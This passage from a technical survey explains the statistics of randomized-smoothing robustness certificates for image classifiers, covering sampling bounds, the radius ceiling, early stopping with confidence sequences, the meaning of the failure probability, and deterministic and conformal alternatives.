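Using the raw share of 0.99 would give a radius of 0.582. This is a reasonable estimate but has no guarantee, because the raw share overstates the true share in about half of all runs. In this example, the guaranteed radius is less than 2% smaller.

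Lowering the allowed failure probability $\alpha$ a thousandfold, to $10^{-6}$, reduces the radius from the same votes by less than 1%, to about 0.568. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet hardly depended on $\alpha$.

### The ceiling on the radius

The cost is much larger when the votes are nearly unanimous. If all $n$ votes go to A, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, as for the coin that always came up heads, so no input can get a radius above

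$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

The table gives this ceiling for $\alpha = 0.001$, beside the radius when 99% of the votes go to A.

| Votes $n$ | Bound if unanimous | Ceiling | Ceiling at $\sigma=0.25$ | Radius at $\sigma=0.25$ with 99% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | $1.50\,\sigma$ | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | $2.46\,\sigma$ | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\,\sigma$ | 0.80 | 0.55 |
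| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.81\,\sigma$ | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The last column levels off just below 0.58, the value for an exactly known share of 99%. The ceiling keeps rising, but very slowly. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of $4\sigma$ needs roughly $10^5$ votes. Solving the formula for $n$ gives about 218,000 votes for $4\sigma$, 24 million for $5\sigma$ and 7 billion for $6\sigma$. At their speed on ImageNet, 24 million votes would take more than seven hours for a single image.

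A better formula can't avoid this. If the true share is slightly above $\alpha^{1/n}$, then $n$ votes are unanimous with probability slightly above $\alpha$. Any fixed rule that gave a bound larger than that share for a unanimous count would therefore be wrong with probability above $\alpha$.

In the extreme case, a network returns A for every input. A deterministic verifier could certify it at any radius, but CERTIFY with 100,000 votes at $\sigma=0.25$ returns a radius of 0.95.

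The ceiling explains an odd feature of published results. Cohen and colleagues report approximate certified accuracy, which is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct class and a radius of at least $r$. Plotted against $r$, it falls gradually and then drops straight to zero. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, it is 25% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at 1.0, because the ceiling is 0.95. On ImageNet at $\sigma=0.5$, it is 29% at 1.5 and zero at 2.0, with a ceiling of 1.91. (A summary table in the paper lists $\sigma=0.5$ beside an accuracy of 19% at radius 2. That must be a slip, and the detailed table attributes the 19% to $\sigma=1$.)

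The drop is vertical because every image with a unanimous vote gets the same radius, $3.81\sigma$. Its height is the share of images that $f$ classified correctly on all 100,000 noisy copies. One dissenting vote lowers an image's radius to $3.74\sigma$. Many of the images with unanimous votes may have much larger true radii, but 100,000 samples are too few to certify them, so the drop doesn't mean that the smoothed classifier suddenly becomes fragile at $3.81\sigma$.

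### Three reasons for a small radius

A certified radius can be small because $g$ changes its answer nearby, because the worst-case formula underestimates the radius of a robust $g$, or because there were too few votes. These causes can be separated in examples where the true radius of $g$ is known. The table uses $\sigma=1$ and three base networks: a linear classifier whose boundary is 2 away from the input, the earlier one-dimensional classifier that returns B only between 0.01 and 0.06, and the network that always returns A. The last column assumes that $n=100{,}000$ and that the vote count equals its expected value. Finite radii are rounded down.

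| Base network | True radius of $g$ | Radius from exact vote shares | Radius from 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 2 | 1.97 |
| B on a short interval | unlimited | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Always A | unlimited | unlimited | 3.81 |

The radius is small for the linear classifier because $g$ is fragile. The formula causes almost all of the shortfall for the interval classifier, and sampling causes all of it for the constant network.

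More votes would help only in the last row. A user can recognize this case from the count, since a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote means that the sample size limits the radius. The first two rows have almost the same share of votes for A, 97.7% and 98.0%. Telling them apart requires other evidence about $f$, or an attack that finds a point just beyond the certified radius where $g$ changes its answer.

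Deterministic radii can also be small because the classifier is fragile or the bound is loose, but sampling error does not reduce them. For the two-input network in the background section, the Lipschitz radius and the exact smoothing radius at $\sigma=0.25$ are both 0.500, but 100,000 sampled votes would certify only about 0.493.

### Larger radii from the same votes

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that the Clopper-Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary. With $n$ votes, only $n+1$ counts are possible, so the error rate can equal $\alpha$ for at most $n+1$ values of the true share. For a true share above $\alpha^{1/n}$, the error rate is zero because the bound never exceeds $\alpha^{1/n}$.

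His remedy is to add a random number $W$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and use the bound

$$\inf\{\,p : \mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p) > k) + W\,\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p) = k) > \alpha\,\}.$$

Setting $W=1$ gives the ordinary bound, and any smaller $W$ gives a higher bound. The error rate is now exactly $\alpha$ for every true share. Voráček also proves that no other confidence interval based on the count is better at excluding shares that are too low.

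The gain is largest at the ceiling. For a unanimous vote the new bound is $(\alpha/W)^{1/n}$, so the ceiling varies from run to run. With 100,000 votes, the old ceiling was $3.81\sigma$. Under the new bound, half of all runs get more than $3.84\sigma$, and one run in a hundred gets more than about $4.07\sigma$. If $W$ is below 0.001, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite, which is still within the permitted error rate. Two runs with identical votes can return different radii, and the guarantee fails if a user redraws $W$ until the radius looks good.

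Setting $p_B = 1-\underline{p}$ also shrinks the certified radius. If A has 99% of the votes on CIFAR-10 and the other nine classes share the rest equally, the full formula with exact shares gives a radius of 0.67 at $\sigma=0.25$, while the two-class formula gives 0.58. When A has less than half the votes, as in the earlier example with a 40% share, CERTIFY almost always abstains.

The full formula requires an upper bound on $p_B$ as well as a lower bound on $p_A$, and the two bounds must share the allowed failure probability $\alpha$. Voráček splits $\alpha$ between them and computes the upper bound from the rival class with the most votes. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1$, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

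This two-way split is sound if a separate sample has already fixed A. The true runner-up is then one particular class, and the rival with the most votes has at least as many votes as it does. An upper bound computed from that rival's count is therefore at least as high as one computed from the runner-up's own count. Only the lower bound on A and the upper bound on the true runner-up can fail, so half of $\alpha$ for each is enough. This reasoning doesn't hold if the same votes also choose A. Delattre and colleagues call the split an error. They argue that the runner-up isn't known in advance, so $\alpha$ has to cover every class, and they cite a counterexample in their code. In their account of the standard correction, they choose the leading class from the same votes, which may explain the disagreement.

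Their own solution is to group the classes into buckets. The program uses a first sample of 100 votes to identify the leader and the runner-up, then puts all other classes into one bucket. If that bucket has more votes than the runner-up, the program moves its largest classes into separate buckets, one at a time, until the shared bucket no longer has more. It then uses a second sample to bound each bucket's share, with $\alpha$ divided by the number of buckets. There were typically three to five buckets, even on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

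With 10,000 votes, dividing $\alpha=0.001$ by 1,000 lowers the largest certifiable radius from $3.20\sigma$ to $2.99\sigma$, while dividing it by four lowers it only to $3.15\sigma$. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the full formula did better when the noise was high and the votes were spread out, and CERTIFY's two-class formula did better when the votes were concentrated. The grouped version came close to the better of the two in each case and sometimes beat both. Grouping isn't needed when a separate sample picks the leading class, however, if half of $\alpha$ is enough for each bound.

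*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) bounds the gap between the top two classes directly instead of bounding each share separately. The method searches for the smallest gap consistent with the votes, which is a harder optimization problem than computing a Clopper-Pearson bound. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 58.2% to 61.4% at a reported radius of 2.5. At radii from 3.0 to 4.5, the reported accuracy is a constant 53.8%, while the standard method gives zero. These figures are hard to reconcile with the argument above that no fixed rule can exceed the ceiling, so they need independent confirmation.

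Liang also considers smoothed classifiers that average the network's scores instead of counting votes. For these classifiers, the method computes the top class's lead on each noisy copy and bounds the average lead, so it needs only one interval instead of one per class. At $\sigma=0.5$ and a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 15.7% to 17.3% with 100 samples, but only from 32.2% to 32.9% with 500.

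### Stopping early

For many inputs, 100,000 votes are far more than necessary. Voráček calculates that 1,000 votes are enough to tell a share of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with an error probability of about $2\times10^{-9}$. The obvious way to use fewer votes is to check the bound as they come in and stop once it is high enough.

Rechecking an ordinary confidence interval as votes accumulate destroys the guarantee. The interval's error rate of $\alpha$ applies to one check at a sample size fixed in advance, and each further check adds another chance of error. Suppose two classes are exactly tied. At $\alpha=0.001$ the program issues a certificate once one class's vote count is about 3.1 standard deviations above an even split. This is rare at any fixed sample size, but the lead fluctuates as votes accumulate, and the law of the iterated logarithm implies that it will eventually pass any fixed number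 of standard deviations. A program that checks after every vote and keeps sampling until it can issue a certificate will therefore issue a false one with probability 1.

Starting again after an abstention is a milder version of the same mistake, because ten independent attempts, each with an error rate of 0.1%, have a combined error rate of up to 1%. As Voráček notes, a user who finds that 100,000 votes were not quite enough has already used all of $\alpha$ and can't run another test.

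A confidence sequence lets the program stop at any time and for any reason. It gives an interval after every vote, and with probability at least $1-\alpha$ all of these intervals contain the true share, including the one the program stops on.

Voráček builds such sequences in two ways. The simpler one updates the interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and gives the update at $2^k$ votes an error budget of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac1k - \frac1{k+1}$, these budgets add up to $\alpha$ over infinitely many updates. Updating so rarely keeps the individual budgets from shrinking too fast. In the worked example, the last update before 100,000 votes comes at 65,536. With 99% of the votes for A, the radius would be about 0.565 instead of 0.572.

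The other construction uses betting. To test whether the true share is $p$, imagine a game that pays $1/p$ times the stake on a vote for A and $1/(1-p)$ times the stake on any other vote. The player starts with a wealth of 1 and before each vote stakes a fraction $\hat q$ of it on A and the rest against. If the true share is $p$, the expected factor by which wealth changes is

$$p\cdot\frac{\hat q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-\hat q}{1-p} = 1,$$

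so the game is fair whatever $\hat q$ is. A theorem called Ville's inequality says that wealth in a fair game ever reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If a player turns 1 into 1,000, the program can therefore reject that value of $p$ at $\alpha=0.001$, no matter when this happens. To win quickly when $p$ is wrong, the player sets $\hat q$ close to A's share of the votes so far. The same stakes work against every $p$, so the program needs only one record of bets to find all the values it can reject.

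With 100,000 unanimous votes, the betting sequence can certify a radius of at most $3.65\sigma$, compared with $3.81\sigma$ for the ordinary interval. But it needs few votes for easy questions. For example, 13 unanimous votes are enough to certify a positive radius. If A's true share is 99% and $\sigma=0.25$, certifying a radius of 0.5 takes somewhat over 2,000 votes on average.

Voráček compared both constructions with an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and co-workers. That method tries up to four preset sample sizes between 100 and 120,000, with an error rate of $\alpha/4$ for each. Each method had to decide whether CIFAR-10 images could be certified at a given radius with $\sigma=1$. The table gives the average number of votes per image for two trainings of the same network.

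| Network | Radius | Four preset sizes | Powers-of-two type | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| First training | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| First training | 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| Second training | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Second training | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Second training | 2 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

For the powers-of-two type, the experiments updated more often, each time the sample had grown by 10%. All of these averages are far below 100,000. The advantage over the preset sizes ranges from nearly fourfold to about a fifth, depending heavily on the network, so the best row is a poor guide to what another user would save.

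These savings apply to a yes-or-no question about one radius chosen in advance. Measuring the vote share precisely still takes many votes. When Voráček ran the sequences on the first network until the interval was narrower than 0.01, the runs used nearly 200,000 votes per image on average, about twice the usual fixed sample.

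## What is proved and what is left to chance in each kind of guarantee

$\alpha$ limits how often a program issues a false certificate, whether the program draws a fixed number of votes or stops early. Surveys tend to reduce this to a word or two. Brau and colleagues say that smoothing certifies "only in probabilistic terms" and add no such qualification for Lipschitz-bounded networks. The label fits sampled smoothing, but several other guarantees also involve a probability, and in those it refers to something quite different.

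### The guarantees in full

Here $x$ is the input and $r$ is a radius.

- Deterministic verification: for every $x'$ within $r$ of $x$, the network $f$ returns the same class at $x'$ as at $x$.
- Smoothing, computed exactly: for every $x'$ within $r$ of $x$, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the same class at $x'$ as at $x$.
- Smoothing, estimated by sampling: for every $f$ and $x$, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the program's noise draws, the program either abstains or returns a class and a radius such that $g$ returns that class at every $x'$ within the radius.
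- Probabilistic robustness: for a random $x'$ from a stated distribution around $x$, the network $f$ returns the same class at $x'$ as at $x$ with probability at least $1-\tau$.
- Marginal guarantee: however an attacker perturbs each input within $r$, the probability that the program approves a prediction which the attacker has changed is at most $\alpha$, averaged over future inputs.

Deterministic verification and exact smoothing prove the same claim about different functions. When a program can compute the smoothed classifier $g$ exactly, the guarantee is not probabilistic, because the noise enters only through the average that defines $g$.

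Sampling adds a probability to the guarantee. The probability comes before "every $x'$", so a single successful run covers all perturbations at once. If the order were reversed, each perturbation would separately have a 99.9% chance of being harmless, and different perturbations could fail in different runs. Since the ball contains an enormous number of perturbations, every run might leave at least one that changes the prediction, and an attacker could look for it.

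If the lower bound on A's vote share at $x$ holds, the certificate covers every perturbation of $g$'s input within the certified radius, including one that an attacker chooses after seeing the certificate.

| Guarantee | Function certified | What is random | Is every perturbation covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic verification | $f$ | Nothing | Yes |
| Smoothing, computed exactly | $g$ | Nothing | Yes |
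| Smoothing, estimated by sampling | $g$ | The noise drawn during certification | Yes, except in a share of runs of at most $\alpha$ |
| Probabilistic robustness | $f$ | The perturbation, and the sample if the share is an estimate | No, a share of up to $\tau$ may change the class |
| Marginal guarantee | The prediction rule in use, often a smoothed vote | The future input, the calibration data and the noise | Only on average over inputs |

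### What α = 0.001 does not mean

In the previous section's worked example, class A received 99,000 of 100,000 votes at $\sigma=0.25$, and the certified radius was 0.572 with $\alpha=0.001$. If that certificate is true, no perturbation shorter than 0.572 changes $g$'s class, so $\alpha$ is not the fraction of these perturbations that change the prediction. Some do change it if the certificate is false, but $\alpha$ does not measure how many.

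The 0.1% is also not the chance that an attack works. If the certificate is true, no attack on $g$ within the radius can succeed, but if it is false, an attacker who finds a perturbation that changes $g$'s prediction can use it every time. A thousand attempts on one certified input are therefore not a thousand independent 0.1% chances. The certificate doesn't cover attacks on $f$.

Once the program has issued a certificate, that certificate is either true or false, and how often such certificates are false depends on the inputs. The third misreading, and the most natural, is that an issued certificate has a 99.9% chance of being true. The usual wording encourages this. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard phrasing that sampled certificates hold with a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, which is correct in its technical sense.

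The same guarantee, with the same $\alpha$, can hold whether none or nearly all of the issued certificates are false. If $f$ returns A for every input, CERTIFY can never issue a false certificate. For a two-class linear classifier and an input almost exactly on its boundary, where A has 50.001% of the votes, about 999 runs in 1,000 end in abstention. Nearly all the certificates from the remaining runs are false, because they either name the wrong class or give too large a radius. The share of issued certificates that are false in a whole test set therefore needs a separate calculation.

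Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a given network and input, $\alpha$ bounds how often CERTIFY errs over its own noise draws. At $\alpha = 0.001$, it errs in at most one run in 1,000 on average.

The true rate of false certificates is often lower. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) defines a failure as a run in which the estimated bound exceeds the true vote share. Such a run produces a false certificate only if $g$'s output changes within the overstated radius. In the earlier example where $f$ returns B only on a short interval, $g$ returns A everywhere, so a run whose bound is too high still gives a true certificate.

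### How wrong a false certificate usually is

A false certificate usually gives a radius that is only slightly too large. To see why, take a linear classifier, for which the radius formula is exact, and suppose A's true share is 99%. At $\sigma=0.25$ the true radius is

$$0.25 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 0.5816.$$

With 100,000 votes, the expected number of votes against A is 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 31. The lower bound exceeds 99% only if the actual number is about 903 or fewer, roughly three standard deviations below the average. This happens in about one run in 1,000.

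Larger overstatements of the radius require more luck in the sampling, and their probability falls very quickly with size. About half of the false certificates overstate the radius by less than 0.1%, so they report a radius below 0.5822. An overstatement of more than 0.5% occurs in about one run in 40,000, and one of more than 1% in about three runs in ten million.

The error can be a little larger when the votes are nearly unanimous. If A's true share is 99.99%, the true radius is 0.930. In about one run in 22,000, all 100,000 votes go to A and CERTIFY returns 0.953, which is 2.5% too large. Near a tie, the relative error can be arbitrarily large, because the true radius is close to zero or the certificate names the wrong class. The absolute error is still tiny. In the near-tie example above, at $\sigma=0.25$, about half of the false certificates have a radius below 0.0002.

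These figures describe bad luck in sampling and don't apply if an assumption of the method fails. For instance, the votes must be independent, so $f$ must not change its behaviour according to earlier queries. Voráček and Hein describe a program that violates this by returning class 0 on its first million calls and class 1 afterwards. For any choice of $\alpha$, CERTIFY would count a unanimous vote for class 0 and return the largest possible radius, even though after enough calls the vote would be unanimous for class 1.

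### Robust to most perturbations

Probabilistic robustness concerns the original network and leaves the perturbation itself to chance. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes a measure introduced by Webb and co-workers, the probability of drawing an adversarial example from a chosen distribution $p(\cdot\,|\,x)$ around the input:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{P}_{X' \sim p(\cdot|x)}\big(f(X') \ne f(x)\big).$$

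A deterministic verifier determines only whether an adversarial example exists. It is also useful to know how often a random perturbation would produce one if the perturbations come from sensor noise or other sources that aren't trying to cause an error. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to training. They argue that training against the worst perturbation is overly conservative and reduces accuracy, so they train networks to withstand most perturbations instead.

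Estimating $\mathcal{I}$ from samples adds a second probability. *PRoA* (2022) samples perturbed images and can establish, for example, that fewer than 1% of perturbations are adversarial, with more than 99.9% confidence. The 1% is $\tau$, the share of perturbations that may succeed, and the remaining 0.1% corresponds to $\alpha$, the error rate of the sampling. A smoothing certificate has an $\alpha$ but no $\tau$, so it is a mistake to read its $\alpha$ as a share of perturbations.

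Other methods combine the relaxed guarantee with tools from deterministic verification. *PROVEN* (2018) uses linear bounds on the network and a known distribution of perturbations to certify much larger perturbations than the corresponding worst-case analysis, with a guarantee of 99.99%. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses sampling to tighten the linear bounds and studies how much the result degrades when samples underestimate the true ranges. It groups PROVEN and randomized smoothing together as methods with probabilistic robustness guarantees. The grouping is reasonable as a description of technique, but it obscures the fact that PROVEN's guarantee leaves out some perturbations while randomized smoothing's covers them all.

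In high dimensions that difference can be very large. Suppose a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has its boundary at a distance of 0.1 from the input, and perturbations are drawn uniformly from the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation's component in any one direction has a standard deviation of about 0.018. To cross the boundary, the perturbation needs a component of 0.1 in one particular direction, which is more than five standard deviations and happens fewer than two times in a hundred million. The classifier is almost perfectly robust in the probabilistic sense at radius 1, yet an attacker can change its answer with a perturbation only slightly longer than 0.1.

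Smoothing starts from the same kind of measurement. In the worked example, the votes show with 99.9% confidence that $f$ returns A on at least 98.9% of Gaussian perturbations of $x$, which is probabilistic robustness of $f$. The radius theorem then implies, with the same confidence, that the smoothed classifier $g$ returns A under every perturbation shorter than 0.572, but it doesn't imply this for $f$.

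### Smoothing without sampling

Computing the vote shares exactly would eliminate $\alpha$, along with the abstentions and the upper limit on the radius that come from having too few votes. The certificate would still apply to $g$. Methods that do this are called derandomized or deterministic smoothing, and they need either noise with few enough possible values to try them all or a base model simple enough to analyse.

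Gaussian noise on an image has neither property when $f$ is a deep network. Even if each of 3,072 pixel values could receive only two noise values, there would be $2^{3072}$ noisy copies to evaluate. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) avoids this problem for the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes in all the pixel values.

The existing method for this norm added independent uniform noise to each pixel value. Levine and Feizi use random thresholds instead. For each pixel value $x_i$ between 0 and 1, their program draws a threshold $s_i$ uniformly between 0 and $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ sets the noise level and is at least 0.5 in the simplest case. If $s_i$ is below 1, the threshold splits the interval from 0 to 1 in two, and the program replaces $x_i$ with the midpoint of the part that contains it. If $s_i$ is above 1, the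 program replaces $x_i$ with 0.5, which carries no information about the original value.

Suppose a pixel can take only the values 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and $2\lambda = 5/4$. There are then five equally likely thresholds, four halfway between neighboring pixel values and a fifth at 9/8. The table shows what the network receives when the pixel is 1/4 and what it receives when an attacker raises the pixel to 1/2.

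| Threshold | Network receives for 1/4 | Network receives for 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 9/16 | 9/16 |
| 3/8 | 3/16 | 11/16 |
| 5/8 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| 7/8 | 7/16 | 7/16 |
| 9/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The attack makes a difference only when the threshold falls between the old value and the new one, which is one case in five. In general this has probability $|\delta_i|/(2\lambda)$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to the pixel. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that the attack alters anything the network receives is at most

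$$\sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}.$$

In all other cases the network receives exactly the same image before and after the attack, so its vote is the same. No vote share can therefore change by more than $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$. The top class keeps its lead as long as the perturbation's $\ell_1$ size is below the certified radius, $\lambda(p_A - p_B)$.

Adding up the probabilities is valid even if the thresholds depend on one another, and this is what makes the method deterministic. Independent thresholds would require $(2\lambda q)^d$ runs of the network, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $q$ is the number of steps between 0 and 1, which is 255 for ordinary image files. Levine and Feizi instead use one random number $s_{\text{base}}$ for the whole image and set

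$$s_i = (s_{\text{base}} + v_i) \bmod 2\lambda.$$

The developer generates the offsets $v_i$ once, when training the network, and stores them with it, so only $s_{\text{base}}$ varies. Each threshold is still uniform on its own, as the proof requires. Since $s_{\text{base}}$ has $2\lambda q$ possible values, the program can try them all. At the highest noise level in the reported experiments, this takes 3,091 runs of the network.

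The offsets keep the images informative. If all pixels shared one threshold, the network would receive a uniform grey image whenever that threshold was above 1. At the highest noise level, this would happen in 92% of the runs, and the network's vote in those runs would be the same for every input.

The same trick fails for additive noise, as Levine and Feizi show with a two-pixel counterexample. Let $f$ return 1 if the first value exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise, and add the same random number to both pixels. The noise never changes the difference between them, so every vote is for class 1 at $(0.8, 0.2)$ and for class 0 at $(0.6, 0.4)$. The vote share for class 1 drops from 1 to 0 between inputs only 0.4 apart in $\ell_1$ distance. With independent uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5, it could change by at most 0.4.

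Levine and Feizi compared their method with sampled uniform noise. The sampled version used 100,000 votes and a failure probability of 0.001. The table gives the highest certified accuracy each method reached on CIFAR-10 across 15 noise levels and two ways of training.

| $\ell_1$ radius | Sampled uniform noise | Deterministic thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 2.0 | 47.1% | 51.3% |
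| 4.0 | 27.1% | 36.5% |

Within an $\ell_1$ radius of 4, an attacker can switch four pixel values from black to white, or change 1,020 values by one grey level each. At the highest noise level, certification took 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.44.

Only part of the improvement comes from removing the sampling. Levine and Feizi also tested random, independent thresholds with sampled votes. At medium noise levels these did about as well as additive noise, so the deterministic version's advantage there came mainly from exact vote shares. At high noise levels the random thresholds were already much better than additive noise, probably because the network can learn to ignore a single grey value more easily than a wide range of meaningless ones. At the lowest noise level the two differed little, and additive noise was slightly ahead with one of the two kinds of training.

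The guarantee has no failure probability, but it covers only images whose values lie on the 256 grey levels. This restriction is mild, since an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file can't use other values. The guarantee also covers only the $\ell_1$ norm. On CIFAR-10, the largest $\ell_2$ ball inside an $\ell_1$ ball of radius 4 has a radius of only about 0.07. Levine and Feizi left the extension to other norms open, and the deterministic $\ell_2$ method they cite takes time exponential in the dimension.

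The certificate still does not apply to $f$. In this method the network receives only the midpoints, so the proof does not depend on its prediction for the original image. The stored offsets are also part of the definition of $g$, so generating new ones creates a different classifier that has to be certified separately.

### An exact calculation for simple models

Smoothing with Gaussian noise can be computed exactly when the base model is simple. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) does this for decision stumps, each of which compares one feature of the input with a threshold and returns one of two scores. An ensemble averages the scores of many stumps and predicts one of two classes depending on whether the average exceeds 0.5.

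The program first groups the stumps by feature. Because the noise on each feature is independent, the groups' total scores are also independent. Each group's score changes only at its thresholds, and the normal distribution gives the exact probability that the noisy feature lies between any two of them. The program then combines the groups one at a time.

Suppose three stumps each use a different feature and return 0 or 1. Under noise, they return 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The table gives the distribution of the total after each step.

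| Stumps included | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.100 | 0.900 | – | – |
| Two | 0.020 | 0.260 | 0.720 | – |
| Three | 0.006 | 0.092 | 0.398 | 0.504 |

The average exceeds 0.5 when the total is 2 or 3, so class 1 has a vote share of exactly 0.902. The usual formula gives a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.902) \approx 1.29\sigma$. Computing it requires no sampling, so the certificate has no failure probability.

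If the scores were arbitrary, the number of possible totals would grow exponentially with the number of stumps. Horváth and colleagues therefore round each score to a grid, typically of 100 values, so that different combinations often give the same total and the table stays small. They round the scores when building the smoothed model, so the certificate is exact for the smoothed version of the rounded ensemble.

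In telling handwritten 1s from 5s, exact calculation raised the average certified radius by 33.1% compared with sampling 100,000 votes, and took less than a thousandth of a second per image. The whole gain comes from removing the sampling error, which is large here because many of the votes are nearly unanimous and the number of samples limits the radius they can certify.

They also compared their method with an earlier deterministic one by Wang and co-workers, which certifies a stump ensemble without smoothing. For 2s against 6s at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.8, their method had a certified accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 23.0% for the earlier one. Accuracy on unaltered images was 96.3%, compared with 86.3%. Both methods are free of sampling error, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because the two sets of ensembles were trained differently. Wang and co-workers' certificates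 also apply to the ensemble itself, not to a smoothed version of it.

One of their experiments on breast-cancer data shows how far $g$ can be from the model that a developer trained. After smoothing with noise at $\sigma=1$, an ensemble trained for that noise classified every test case correctly, while an ensemble trained on clean data classified only 26.3% correctly. The certificates were exact for both ensembles. The second ensemble's certified accuracy was still 25.5% at a radius of 0.75, so its smoothed predictions were very stable but mostly wrong.

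### Guarantees averaged over future inputs

Deterministic smoothing removes the sampling by restricting the norm or the model. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* restricts neither and avoids most of the sampling by weakening the guarantee. Its method, ProxC, runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred inputs before deployment. For each later input, it uses a test that takes little compute to decide whether to approve the prediction as robust.

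The quick test adds one draw of noise to the input, runs the network once, and approves the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ (unrelated to the noise level above). One score is not enough to prove anything about an individual input. The guarantee comes entirely from how the developer chooses $\lambda$. Conformal risk control sets it using a calibration set, a sample of inputs from the same source as the future ones, so that the average error rate on future inputs stays below a chosen level. The calibration inputs need no labels.

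The developer first runs the full certificate on each calibration input $x_i$, at the radius $r$ of interest. If it succeeds, no perturbation within $r$ can change the prediction, so approving that input can't be a mistake. Only approvals of uncertified inputs can be wrong. The developer therefore adds one draw of noise $\varepsilon_i$ to each calibration input and chooses the lowest threshold for which

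$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : x_i \text{ uncertified, but the test approves } x_i+\varepsilon_i\}}{n+1} \ \le\ \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The extra 1 on the left stands for the future input, which the calculation treats as an error because nobody has seen it yet. The right-hand side is lower than $\alpha$ because the calibration inputs are clean, while an attacker may have altered the future input to make approval more likely. The test includes Gaussian noise, so the radius theorem limits how much a perturbation can raise the probability of approval. Calibrating to this stricter level on clean inputs therefore keeps the error rate below $\alpha$ on perturbed ones.

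The stricter level soon becomes demanding. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\sigma=0.5$ and 500 calibration inputs, the formula gives the following limits.

| Radius $r$ | Stricter level | Uncertified inputs that the test may approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 24 |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.41% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.083% | Not achievable |

At a radius of 0.75, the extra 1 alone exceeds the limit, so the only valid choice is to approve nothing. Approving any inputs would require a calibration set of at least about 1,200 inputs. A second version, ProxC-H, uses thousands of noise draws per calibration input to bound the effect of a perturbation on each input separately. This is tighter than a bound on the average, and ProxC-H reached a radius of 0.75 on ImageNet.

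After calibration, each robustness decision takes one run of the network. The predicted class usually still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input, for a total of 51 runs, compared with 2,000 for the full certificate in the same experiments. ProxC-A, a version that needs less computation, takes both the class and the approval from one noisy copy and never runs the full certificate, even in calibration. Its guarantee is weaker in another way, because the prediction is random. The guarantee limits how often the program approves a prediction that differs from the network's prediction on the clean input, but it does not certify any fixed classifier.

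What the user gives up is, above all, the guarantee for each input. CERTIFY's error rate of 0.1% applies to every input separately, however unusual. ProxC's 5% is an average over inputs, so the rate can be much higher for a rare class or an unusual kind of image, provided that it is lower elsewhere. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer who happens to draw an unrepresentative one can exceed 5% on all future inputs together. If the source of the inputs changes, the guarantee lapses until the developer recalibrates. (The full certificates used in calibration are themselves sampled, and allowing for their errors raises the bound from 5% to 5.1%.)

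The permitted 5% is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. If the test approves half of the inputs, up to one approval in ten can be wrong, and if it approves very few, most approvals can be wrong. On a task of sorting news articles by topic, with up to five inserted tokens, the test approved 4.5% of the inputs and the measured risk was 3.3%. This risk appears to count approvals of inputs that the full certificate had rejected. If so, about three quarters of the approved inputs had no certificate, even though the risk was within the permitted 5%. Some of those predictions may still have been robust, since the full certificate can reject robust inputs.

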